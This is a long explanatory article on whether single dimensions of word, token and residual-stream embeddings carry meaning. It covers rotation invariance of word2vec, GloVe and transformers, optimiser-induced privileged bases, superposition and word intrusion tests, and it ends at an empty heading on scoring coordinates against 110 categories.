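# Do single dimensions of word and token embeddings carry meaning, and can they be edited one at a time?

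## Word vectors, token vectors and what a coordinate is

A word embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that represents a word in a computer program. Language models and many simpler text-processing programs calculate with these vectors instead of letters. Each position in a vector is a coordinate, or dimension. If a program gives every word 300 numbers, coordinate 31 has a value for "queen", a value for "cardboard", and a value for every other word in the vocabulary. Those values may measure something a person could name, such as how feminine or how negative a word is. If they do, someone might be able to change that property of a word by changing one number.

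In the earliest word vectors, each number had a meaning by design and could be edited separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to the psychologist Charles Osgood, whose group described words in 1957 by three ratings: how pleasant the word is, how intense an emotion it provokes, and how much control it suggests. In the textbook's example, "heartbreak" is the vector [2.5, 5.7, 3.6]. Raising the first number to 7 would describe a more pleasant word without changing the other two ratings. Such vectors take a lot of work to make. Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, point out that the experimenter has to choose the scales in advance, without knowing whether they will suffice, and then collect human judgements for every word on every scale.

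### Axes with names

Lund and Burgess replaced the judges with counts of which words appear near each other. Their procedure, Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), slides a window over a large body of text and gives nearby words a higher score the closer together they are. In their example, which uses the sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell" and a five-word window, the row for "barn" records the words before it: 4 for "past", 3 for "raced", 2 for "horse", and 6 for "the", which occurs twice (5 for the adjacent one, 1 for the distant one). The column for "barn" records the words after it. Joining a word's row and column gives its vector. Lund and Burgess used about 160 million words from Usenet discussion groups and a vocabulary of roughly 70,000, so each vector had about 140,000 coordinates, but they found that their results relied on only the 100 to 200 coordinates that varied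 most.

Every axis in HAL has a name, because every axis is a word in the vocabulary. Nielsen and Hansen describe several alternatives in *Creating semantic representations*, including explicit semantic analysis, where each axis is a document. The original version of that method used about 240,000 Wikipedia articles.

However, the name of such an axis only describes what the program counted, which is seldom a property of the word. A high value for "cherry" on the "pie" axis means that "cherry" often appears near "pie". No axis stands for being a fruit. That property shows up, if at all, as a pattern across "pie", "sugar" and many other axes. Jurafsky and Martin note the related problem that "car" and "automobile" get separate axes, and nothing in the vectors connects them.

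### Comparing two vectors

Most uses of word vectors depend on comparing them. The basic operation is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

Jurafsky and Martin count how often three context words ("a", "computer" and "pie") appear near each target word in a few snippets of text. The vector for "cherry" is [1, 0, 1], for "strawberry" [0, 0, 2] and for "information" [1, 1, 0]. The dot product of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 2. For "cherry" and "information" it is 1, and for "strawberry" and "information" it is 0.

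Long vectors distort the comparison. The length of a vector, written |a|, is the square root of its dot product with itself, and frequent words have long count vectors simply because they turn up near everything. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the small example, it is 2 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.71, for "cherry" and "strawberry", and 0.5 for "cherry" and "information".

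The correction matters more with realistic counts. In the textbook's Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", "cherry" is [442, 8, 2], "strawberry" is [60, 0, 0] and "information" is [5, 3982, 3325]. The raw dot product of "cherry" with "information" (40,716) is larger than with "strawberry" (26,520), but the cosine of "cherry" is only 0.018 with "information" and nearly 1 with "strawberry". "Digital", at [5, 1683, 1670], has a cosine of 0.996 with "information".

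Both measures sum over all the coordinates, so a good similarity score is evidence about the whole vectors and does not by itself show what any one coordinate contributes.

### Axes with only numbers

From 2013 on, learned vectors largely displaced counted ones. The best-known program is word2vec, and Jurafsky and Martin set out how its main algorithm works. It gives every word a random vector of perhaps 300 numbers. (It also keeps a second vector for each word in its role as a neighbour.) Then it reads through text and makes small adjustments. When "jam" appears next to "apricot", the algorithm changes the numbers so that the dot product of the two vectors rises. It also draws a few words at random, say "Tolstoy", and lowers their dot products with "apricot". Underneath is a guess at how likely a context word c is to be a real neighbour of the word w:

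P(real neighbour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

Training makes that probability high for observed neighbours and low for random words. It doesn't specify what any single coordinate should represent, and Jurafsky and Martin remark that these dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation". Even so, their textbook reports that short, dense vectors of this kind do better than long count vectors in every language-processing task.

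Each word gets one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so the vector is usually called a static word vector. GloVe, an alternative method from 2014, also produces static vectors. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) still uses 300-coordinate GloVe vectors for about 400,000 words, because each vector depends only on the word.

Many linguists and psychologists have concluded that the content of a word in such a space lies entirely in its position relative to other words, and that the coordinates are arbitrary and have no semantic value of their own. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) summarises this view. It is a claim about the axes, not the space as a whole, and distinguishing the two requires two more terms.

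A direction is any line through the space. Reading a vector x along a direction u means taking the dot product u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d, which is usually a weighted mix of many coordinates. Reading coordinate 31 is the special case in which u has a 1 in position 31 and zeros everywhere else. A basis is the set of axes that defines the coordinates. The same vector has different coordinates in a different basis, just as a ship has different map references on two grids. A rotation is a change of basis that keeps all lengths and angles.

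So a property can have a clear direction without having its own coordinate. For example, Nielsen and Hansen took 300-coordinate GloVe vectors for pairs of male and female words, such as family relations and royal titles, and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The second component roughly separated the female words from the male ones. This is decent evidence that the vectors hold information about gender, but not that any single coordinate does, because a principal component is generally a mix of all 300.

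### Three things called an embedding

"Embedding" can mean a static word vector or either of two other objects in the language models behind today's chatbots. A finding about one of the three may not hold for the others.

Such a model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed list. In an example from the transformer chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "thanks for all the" might become the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model then looks up the rows with those indices in a large table. Each row is a token embedding. Like a static word vector, a token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but it is learned together with the model's other parameters and serves as the input to a longer computation.

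After the lookup, a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Jurafsky and Martin show why this is useful with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one because "it" was too tired and the other because "it" was too wide. The token embedding of "it" is the same in both sentences, but some layers later the vectors differ, because "it" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. A vector that depends on the surrounding text is called a contextual vector.

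Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now common name for this running vector, the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues note that people often call these vectors "the embedding" too, but avoid the word themselves, partly because a token's stream often carries information about other tokens. According to Jurafsky and Martin, by the last layers the stream usually represents the next token.

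Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with context in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He collected the vectors of the same word in many sentences ("dog" in one about a road and in another about bacon, for instance) and calculated how much of their variance a single best direction could explain. That share is an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace them all. After he subtracted the share that a single direction explains for randomly chosen words, the average was below 5% in every layer. These models are old and far smaller than current ones, so the figure may not hold for newer models. But it shows why we can't assume that a coordinate's meaning in a table of static vectors survives in a contextual vector.

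The effect of an edit also depends on the kind of vector. Editing a static vector affects only programs that load that table of vectors. Editing a token embedding affects every sentence that contains the token. Many models also use the same table at the output, where the score for predicting token k is the dot product of the final stream vector h with row k. In these models, adding δ to coordinate 31 of that row shifts the score by δ × h₃₁ wherever the model considers token k as the next token, even in texts where k has not yet appeared. An edit to a contextual vector applies only to one token position at one layer, during one run of the model. A name that spans several tokens has no single row in the table, so claims about names and facts need particular care.

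### Three questions about a coordinate

"Coordinate 31 means gender" can be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Does the coordinate correlate with a property that a person can name?
2. Does a model use the coordinate for that property?
3. Does changing the coordinate alter that property and nothing else?

A made-up model with three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃, shows how these questions can have different answers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both +1 for female words and −1 for male words, and x₃ is 1 for royal titles and 0 otherwise. "Queen" is then [1, 1, 1]. The model computes 2 × x₂ and chooses "she" if the result is positive and "he" if it is negative. It scores how royal a word is by computing x₂ + 3 × x₃.

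The first coordinate correlates perfectly with gender, but the model does not use it, so setting it to zero or reversing it changes no output. Someone who only compared coordinates with word lists could not tell it from the second one. The same limit applies to the word intrusion test, in which people pick the odd word out of a list of a coordinate's top scorers. It also applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the vectors. Chersoni and colleagues, following earlier critics, describe probing as indirect evidence about what vectors contain. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, a university lecture, distinguishes representational evidence, such as that from probes, from causal evidence, which comes from intervening in the model's computation.

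The second coordinate passes the causal test because the model uses it for gender, but editing it has side effects. Changing it from 1 to −1 for "queen" moves the pronoun score from 2 to −2, which changes "she" to "he" as intended, but it also lowers the royalty score from 4 to 2. This off-target effect occurs because two computations use the same coordinate. In a real model, thousands may use it. An edit can also have too little effect. If the pronoun rule were x₁ + 2 × x₂ and someone set only the second coordinate to zero, the first would still produce "she", even though the model had been using both.

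For static word vectors, the second question can't be answered until someone specifies which program uses them, because a table of vectors does not compute anything. The third question is the hardest to settle for each of the three objects, because "nothing else" covers every property the vector might affect, including those nobody thought to test, and an experimenter can only check some of them.

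## Why training can leave coordinates without meanings of their own

Word2vec starts with random numbers and adjusts them to fit the text. Its training objective, the formula that training maximises or minimises, does not favour an outcome where coordinate 31 becomes a scale of gender or royalty over one where both properties are spread across all 300 coordinates. This follows because word vectors enter the formulas of word2vec and GloVe only through dot products.

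### What word2vec and GloVe optimise

For a word w, a real neighbour c and k randomly drawn words n₁ to n_k, word2vec maximises

log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−n_k · w)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as before. GloVe works from a table of counts, in which X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i. Pennington and colleagues (2014), in *GloVe*, minimise the sum, over all pairs that occur together, of

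f(X_ij) × (w_i · c_j + b_i + b′_j − log X_ij)²

Here b_i and b′_j are single numbers that belong to each word, and f is a weight that reduces the influence of rare pairs.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products word2vec aims for. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives a short version of the derivation. Suppose the text contains N word–neighbour pairs, #(w) of them with the word w, #(c) with the neighbour c and #(w,c) with both. The random draws then produce the pair (w,c) about k × #(w) × #(c) / N times. If x stands for c · w, the part of the objective that concerns this pair is

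#(w,c) × log σ(x) + (k × #(w) × #(c) / N) × log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

x = log [N × #(w,c) / (#(w) × #(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. If "jam" appears near "apricot" 20 times as often as chance predicts and k is 5, the target is log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39. Word2vec therefore approximates a huge table of these targets by the product of two much thinner tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes GloVe the same way, with log counts as the targets.

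The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, the original proof needs at least as many coordinates as there are words or contexts, but word2vec has only a few hundred. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) objects that we therefore learn nothing from the result about the case people care about, where the vectors have to compress the table. This is a fair objection to the targets, but it doesn't affect the argument about coordinates, which requires only that the objective depend on the vectors through their dot products alone.

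### The proof

Stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors as the rows of a matrix C. The product WCᵀ then contains every dot product in the objective. Now take any invertible matrix A with as many rows and columns as there are coordinates, and replace W with WA and C with CA^(−T), where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse. The new product is

(WA)(CA^(−T))ᵀ = W A A^(−1) Cᵀ = WCᵀ

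Some changes to the vectors leave every dot product between a word and a context the same, so the objective stays the same too. For example, someone could multiply coordinate 31 by ten in every word vector and divide it by ten in every context vector.

A proposition in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) implies that we can choose new vectors for 300 words in one of the two tables, and some equally good solution will give those words exactly those vectors. This holds as long as no vector in the original set or the new set is a weighted sum of the others in its set. Coordinate 31 of "cardboard" could therefore be 5 or −0.002, and the model would fit the text equally well.

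However, most of these changes would affect comparisons between words. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that the only changes that preserve every cosine between word vectors are rotations, with or without a uniform change of scale. The rotation case follows from the same algebra. A rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector alone, so R^(−T) equals R and both tables turn together. Then

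(WR)(WR)ᵀ = W R Rᵀ Wᵀ = WWᵀ

and all dot products between words survive, along with their lengths and cosines. With 300 coordinates, the general changes have 90,000 free numbers and the rotations 44,850. Carrington and her colleagues argue that some of the reported superiority of one set of word vectors over another may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. No test based on cosines can distinguish a set of vectors from its rotations, though.

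The same holds for the vectors that GloVe's users download. Each is the sum of a word's two vectors, so rotating both tables rotates the sum too. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for models that put a prediction layer on top of learned embeddings and concludes that people should not interpret individual coordinate values.

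### King and queen on turned axes

If a space has two meaningful coordinates, royal and male, rotating it by 45 degrees replaces them with (royal − male)/√2 and (royal + male)/√2.

| Word | Royal, male | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| man | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| woman | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The dot product of "king" and "queen" is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0 on the old axes and 0×1.41 + 1.41×0 = 0 on the new ones. For "king" and "man" it is 1 on both sets of axes, and for "man" and "woman" it is −1. The well-known analogy also still holds on the new axes, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is (1.41, 0), the vector for "queen".

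After the axes are turned, changing one number no longer turns "king" into "queen". On the old axes, changing the second number of "king" from 1 to −1 was enough. On the new axes, the first number looks like the one to change, since it is 0 for "king" and 1.41 for "queen". It even ranks the four words as a scale of femininity would, with "queen" and "woman" above "king" and "man". But raising it to 1.41 for "king" gives (1.41, 1.41), which on the old axes is royal 2, male 0. This vector is twice as royal as "king" and has no gender, and its cosine is 0.71 with both "queen" and "king". To reach "queen", the editor would also have to lower the second number from 1.41 to 0.

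Editing a single coordinate works less well as the number of coordinates grows. If the gender direction is a random unit vector in 300 dimensions, its component along a typical coordinate is about 1/√300, or 0.06. Shifting a word's gender by one unit through that coordinate alone therefore takes a change of about 17 units, compared with one unit along the gender direction itself. Nearly all of the larger change is in directions unrelated to gender.

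### Rotating a transformer

A transformer has many more parts than word2vec, and some of them do treat coordinates separately, but the argument still goes through for the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved it. Each block of the model, whether attention or feed-forward, reads the stream through a weight matrix W_in and writes its result back through another matrix, W_out. Let Q be a rotation, and make four replacements:

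- the table of token embeddings E becomes EQ
- every reading matrix W_in becomes QᵀW_in
- every writing matrix W_out becomes W_out Q, and its bias turns the same way
- the output matrix W_head, which computes the scores for the next token, becomes QᵀW_head

If the stream was x, it is now xQ. A block reads xQQᵀW_in = xW_in, as before, so it computes the same result. It adds that result, multiplied by Q, to the stream, so the new sum is the old sum rotated. This holds for every block in turn, and the output matrix undoes the rotation at the end.

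The normalisation between blocks depends partly on the choice of axes. Its common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length, up to a constant, and rotation does not change length. But models usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which is tied to that coordinate's axis. Because a weight matrix comes next, we can multiply its rows by the gains instead and set all the gains to 1. An older form, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction with equal values on all axes. SliceGPT moves the subtraction into the embedding table and the writing matrices, leaving only the division, which rotation does not affect.

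Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by applying random rotations to the weights of a 200-million-parameter model with a single gain per normalisation. The average loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random starts.

Engineers now use this freedom to rotate the axes to compress models. SliceGPT rotates the axes at each block to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, and kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a random rotation in which every new coordinate combines all the old ones with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Later methods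 look for rotations that suit a particular purpose. *La RoSA* (2025) uses them to make the vectors sparse, *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) to make the weights easier to compress, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) to run models privately.

A developer could therefore rotate a model just before release without changing the text it produces, but every statement of the form "coordinate 31 stands for X" would become false. Statements about directions would still hold with each direction u replaced by uQ, because the dot product of uQ with the rotated stream equals that of u with the original stream.

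The proof does not cover the numbers inside a feed-forward block, usually called neurons. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing their values first would change the result. Their individual axes therefore matter to the computation. Apart from the gains, nothing in the architecture makes particular axes matter in token embeddings or the stream.

### How an optimiser can single out axes

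Rotating a good solution gives another good solution, but training might still reach some of them more often than others. Whether it does depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. Rotating the starting vectors therefore rotates the gradients too, and the whole run becomes a rotated copy of the original. If the start favours no direction, all rotations of the final vectors are equally likely, so gender is very unlikely to lie on a single coordinate, such as coordinate 31.

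Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides the step for each parameter by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the signs, so a gradient of (3, 1) leads to a step along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, as in the king and queen example, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). The first step is again along (1, 1), but on the new axes, which is a step along (1, 0) on the old ones. Gradient descent would have moved along (3, 1) on the old axes in both cases.

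Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, considered losses that depend on two matrices only through their product, as in word2vec and GloVe. Singh proved that gradient descent preserves the rotation symmetry of these losses, as does Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales a gradient matrix as a whole. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor break it. Adam preserves only the symmetries of reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

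Attention contains the same kind of product, since how strongly one token draws on another depends on the query and key matrices multiplied together. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Each pair started out computing the same function, but one model had rotated axes inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two kept computing the same function to within rounding error. Under Adam, their outputs differed after one step. By the end of training their query–key products, which rotation alone would leave unchanged, were 56% apart, so the two models had reached different solutions rather than the same solution on different axes.

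GloVe is trained with AdaGrad, which, like Adam, rescales the updates to each number using that number's past gradients. Word2vec uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent, according to *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024). GloVe's axes may therefore be less arbitrary than word2vec's, but the algebra gives no reason to expect an axis favoured by AdaGrad to match anything a person could name.

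### Evidence from trained transformers

In real transformers, the axes of the residual stream do stand out, most visibly in outlier coordinates, whose values are far larger than the rest. To find out why, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of each vector should look like draws from a bell curve. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3 at most depths, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

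Elhage and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike made the extreme values slightly stronger, if anything. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, which suggests that the preferred axes are a by-product of training and are not needed for good performance. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared on the axes where the layers computed, not on those of the stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extremes nearly vanished. They provisionally attributed the extremes to the Adam optimizer, mostly by elimination.

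Caples and Neuhaus (2024) later tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence, but only for a very small model.

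He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used an optimiser called SOAP, which runs Adam on rotated axes that change during training. In a model of 125 million parameters, SOAP cut their measure of outliers, which has a minimum of 1, from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers and adjusting the block to compensate also lowered the measure, to 12.0. They concluded that the most extreme outliers come from an interaction between the optimiser and the architecture.

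The most relevant test for token embeddings comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each and compared excess kurtosis across the versions.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
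| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, one gain per normalisation, and a learned mixing of the embedding coordinates | 0.04 |

Most of the effect remained when Adam was used only for the embedding tables. The last version averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the model trained with Adam, so losing the preferred axes barely affected performance. Muon alone still left 361, so the optimiser is not the only source, and per-coordinate gains are an obvious candidate for the rest.

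*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Adam is the dominant optimiser for language models, and that developers who use Muon typically still train the embeddings with Adam. Switching optimisers only at fine-tuning may have little effect. When *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared the two optimisers in fine-tuning, the weights were nearly identical and the differences in kurtosis were small and uneven.

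There is still some dispute over whether outliers are useful to the model. *S2D* (2026) treats their extreme size as an artefact of optimisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help the model by lengthening the whole vector, so that normalisation shrinks all its other components. When a model was given learned scales before normalisation, which can do the same rescaling, its peak value fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single coordinate stayed high throughout. The two accounts can both be right. A large component along any direction would lengthen the vector, so the need for rescaling can explain why a component is large, while the optimiser can explain why it lies on a single axis.

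Adam also benefits somewhat from the usual axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that GPT-2 trains significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of all its parameters together. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotations mixing parameters across the whole network do more damage than rotations within a layer. These results are compatible with those of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated only the residual stream and found no harm to their models. Adam does not seem to need the stream's axes to get this benefit.

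None of these experiments tested whether individual coordinates carry meaning. High kurtosis shows that a few coordinates hold unusually large values, but those coordinates may not stand for anything a person could name. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, but give no results.

### Penalties, signs and rounding

Training can also tie vectors to their axes on purpose, through a penalty that a rotation would change or a constraint that it would violate. Weight decay, the most common penalty, can't do this because it adds up the squares of the numbers, and a rotation preserves that sum. In the king and queen example, the squares add up to 6 on both sets of axes. Applying weight decay to both tables does rule out stretching, as Carrington and colleagues note, but it still allows every rotation.

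A penalty that adds up absolute values instead does favour particular axes, because the sum is smaller when vectors have more zeros, but these may not be the axes a person would pick. For the four words, the absolute values add up to 6 on the royal and male axes and to 5.66 on the rotated ones, where "king" and "queen" each need only one nonzero number. The penalty therefore favours the rotation that spoiled the edit.

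Forbidding negative numbers also restricts rotations, since rotating a set of non-negative vectors usually makes some entries negative. In the example, it would also rule out the original solution, because "man" and "woman" point in opposite directions and no rotation can make both non-negative. A model under this constraint would have to represent them differently, perhaps with separate coordinates for male and female, which would change the dot products.

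Carrington and her colleagues also give conditions that leave exactly one solution. The coordinates must be uncorrelated in a certain sense and ordered by the size of the context vectors along each axis. These conditions fix the coordinate values, but the axes come from an ordering by size, not from any property of the words. Researchers can also choose a rotation after training, as Zobnin did to redistribute interpretability among the coordinates of word vectors.

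Rounding can also make axes matter. The effect appears negligible at the usual precision of 16 or 32 bits, since Elhage and colleagues could rotate a model both during and after training without harm, but it can be large at 4 bits. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 100 and the other 4,095 are around 1. A 4-bit scale from −7 to 7 needs steps of about 14 to reach 100, so every other coordinate rounds to zero. QuaRot's rotation spreads the outlier equally across all 4,096 coordinates, changing each by only about 1.6, so the rounded numbers keep much more of their information. QuaRot's 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the model's performance on standard tasks. Low precision therefore gives developers a reason to care about the axes, but the axes that suit it best are those that mix everything thoroughly.

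### More features than coordinates

The problem so far has been misaligned axes, which a rotation would fix in the king and queen example. No rotation can fix superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has coordinates. A feature here is a property that the model represents as a direction. A space with d coordinates has only d axes, so if the model represents more than d features, then in any basis some features have no axis of their own.

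The features must then share the space. With two coordinates, for example, three features can sit at equal angles: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and reading it along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A model that discards negative readings recovers the right answer. When A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are both 0.5, half what they should be. The arrangement works well as long as features seldom occur together. Larger spaces leave more room. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016 in size. A model can therefore fit many more than 4,096 directions with little overlap between any two.

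Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for such directions in a one-layer transformer. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and extracted many features that people could interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) takes the same approach. According to the paper, single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with the coordinates.

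In the small example, feature A lies along the axis of coordinate 1. But raising that coordinate by 1 raises the reading for A by 1 and lowers the readings for B and C by 0.5 each. Rotating the axes would not prevent such side effects, because the features themselves overlap.

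## Reading a coordinate from the words that score high on it

The simplest way to look for a meaning in a coordinate is to sort the vocabulary by each word's value on it and read the top of the list. If the list starts with "violin", "cello", "trumpet", "oboe" and "flute", the coordinate seems to relate to musical instruments. But people can find a theme in almost any handful of words, so a fair test must be one that a meaningless list can fail.

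### The word intrusion test

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised such a test for topic models. These programs describe each document as a mixture of topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Other researchers later used the test on word vectors, with coordinates in place of topics. For coordinate 31 it would go like this:

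1. Take the five words with the highest values on the coordinate, here the five instruments.
2. Add an intruder, a word with a low value on this coordinate and a high value on some other one, such as "mortgage".
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one does not belong.
4. Record the share of people who pick the intruder.

The intruder has to score high on some other dimension, because people might otherwise pick it out just for being rare. If the top five words are "lantern", "seventeen", "gravel", "obey" and "Portugal", and the intruder is "mortgage", nothing makes the intruder stand out. People have to guess, and on average one guess in six will be right. Many later studies, including *SPINE* (2017), use four top words and one intruder, which raises the chance level to 20%.

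A list can have a theme and still score low. One of the topics that Chang and colleagues extracted from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although it was one of the topic's own top five. The topic therefore scored low, even though the other four words were clearly about politics. Scores also tended to be a little lower for words with many dictionary senses.

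A high score on this test has a different limit: it covers only five words out of perhaps 50,000. Even if everyone spotted "mortgage" among the instruments, we wouldn't know whether "piano" and "drum" come next on the coordinate or somewhere in the middle.

### Low ends, rare words and cost

In a topic model, only a topic's most probable words are worth reading, because probabilities can't be negative. For a coordinate of a word vector, the words with the lowest values can be as informative as those with the highest. Training does not fix the coordinate's sign, so a group of related words, such as instruments, is as likely to get the lowest values as the highest. A test that uses only the highest values would miss the group about half the time.

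Spillner, Porzel and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Conceptual Shadows* that two coordinates in a public set of 300-coordinate GloVe vectors capture how formal a word is. Formal words such as "coercive" (−3.15) and "deleterious" (−3.10) have strongly negative values on coordinate 105, and informal words such as "wanna" (−3.94) and "lol" (−3.87) have strongly negative values on coordinate 140. Neither coordinate had a strongly positive value for any word they inspected. However, the ten words at the informal end also include "song" and "movie", which aren't slang, so coordinate 140 may reflect the kind of website where a word appears as much as its formality. The researchers noticed these two coordinates because their values were unusually large. When they sorted the vocabulary by other coordinates chosen at random, they found no common theme.

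Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran the test at both ends of all 512 coordinates of a set of word2vec vectors. Three people each judged all 1,024 lists and found the intruder 31% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This rose to 42% after a transformation meant to find more readable axes. If people always solved the readable lists and guessed on the rest, 31% would mean that about one end in seven was readable. All three people picked the intruder in 90 lists, but they all picked the same wrong word in 120. So the "taxis" problem may be common in word vectors, and the test may miss some themes that have one odd word among the top four.

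Researchers usually run the test on frequent words. *Word Equations* (2020), for example, starts from the 20,000 most frequent words and filters them further. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) tried a more realistic vocabulary, applying the SPINE method to French news text with 323,000 different words. People had found 75% of the intruders when SPINE was used with the 15,000 most frequent English words. On the French text, 19 master's students in language processing confidently found only 36%, or 56% counting the cases where they hesitated between the intruder and another word. Vocabulary size is probably not the whole explanation, since the studies also differ in language and format (the French lists had four words, and the students could mark that they were hesitating). Still, the 75% doesn't carry over to words in general.

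Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early participants needed too much general knowledge to judge them, and Prouteau and colleagues removed most names. We can therefore learn very little from their scores about whether a coordinate holds a fact about a person or a city.

Paying people to read the word lists is inexpensive, although cost is a common complaint. Reading both ends of 300 coordinates with eight people per list takes 4,800 answers. Chang and colleagues paid online workers 7 to 15 cents for ten lists, and at those rates the answers would cost under $75. The larger burden is organising a new round of judgements for every new set of vectors.

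Musil and Mareček replaced the people with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The model tended to choose words in certain positions, so they asked each question with the intruder in each of the five positions and counted it as solved if at least three answers were correct. It solved about 28% of the word2vec lists, close to the human result. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) replaces the judge with a score that divides the distance between the intruder and the top words by the distance among the top words. The score is high when the top words are close together and the intruder is far from them.

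### Scoring coordinates against 110 categories

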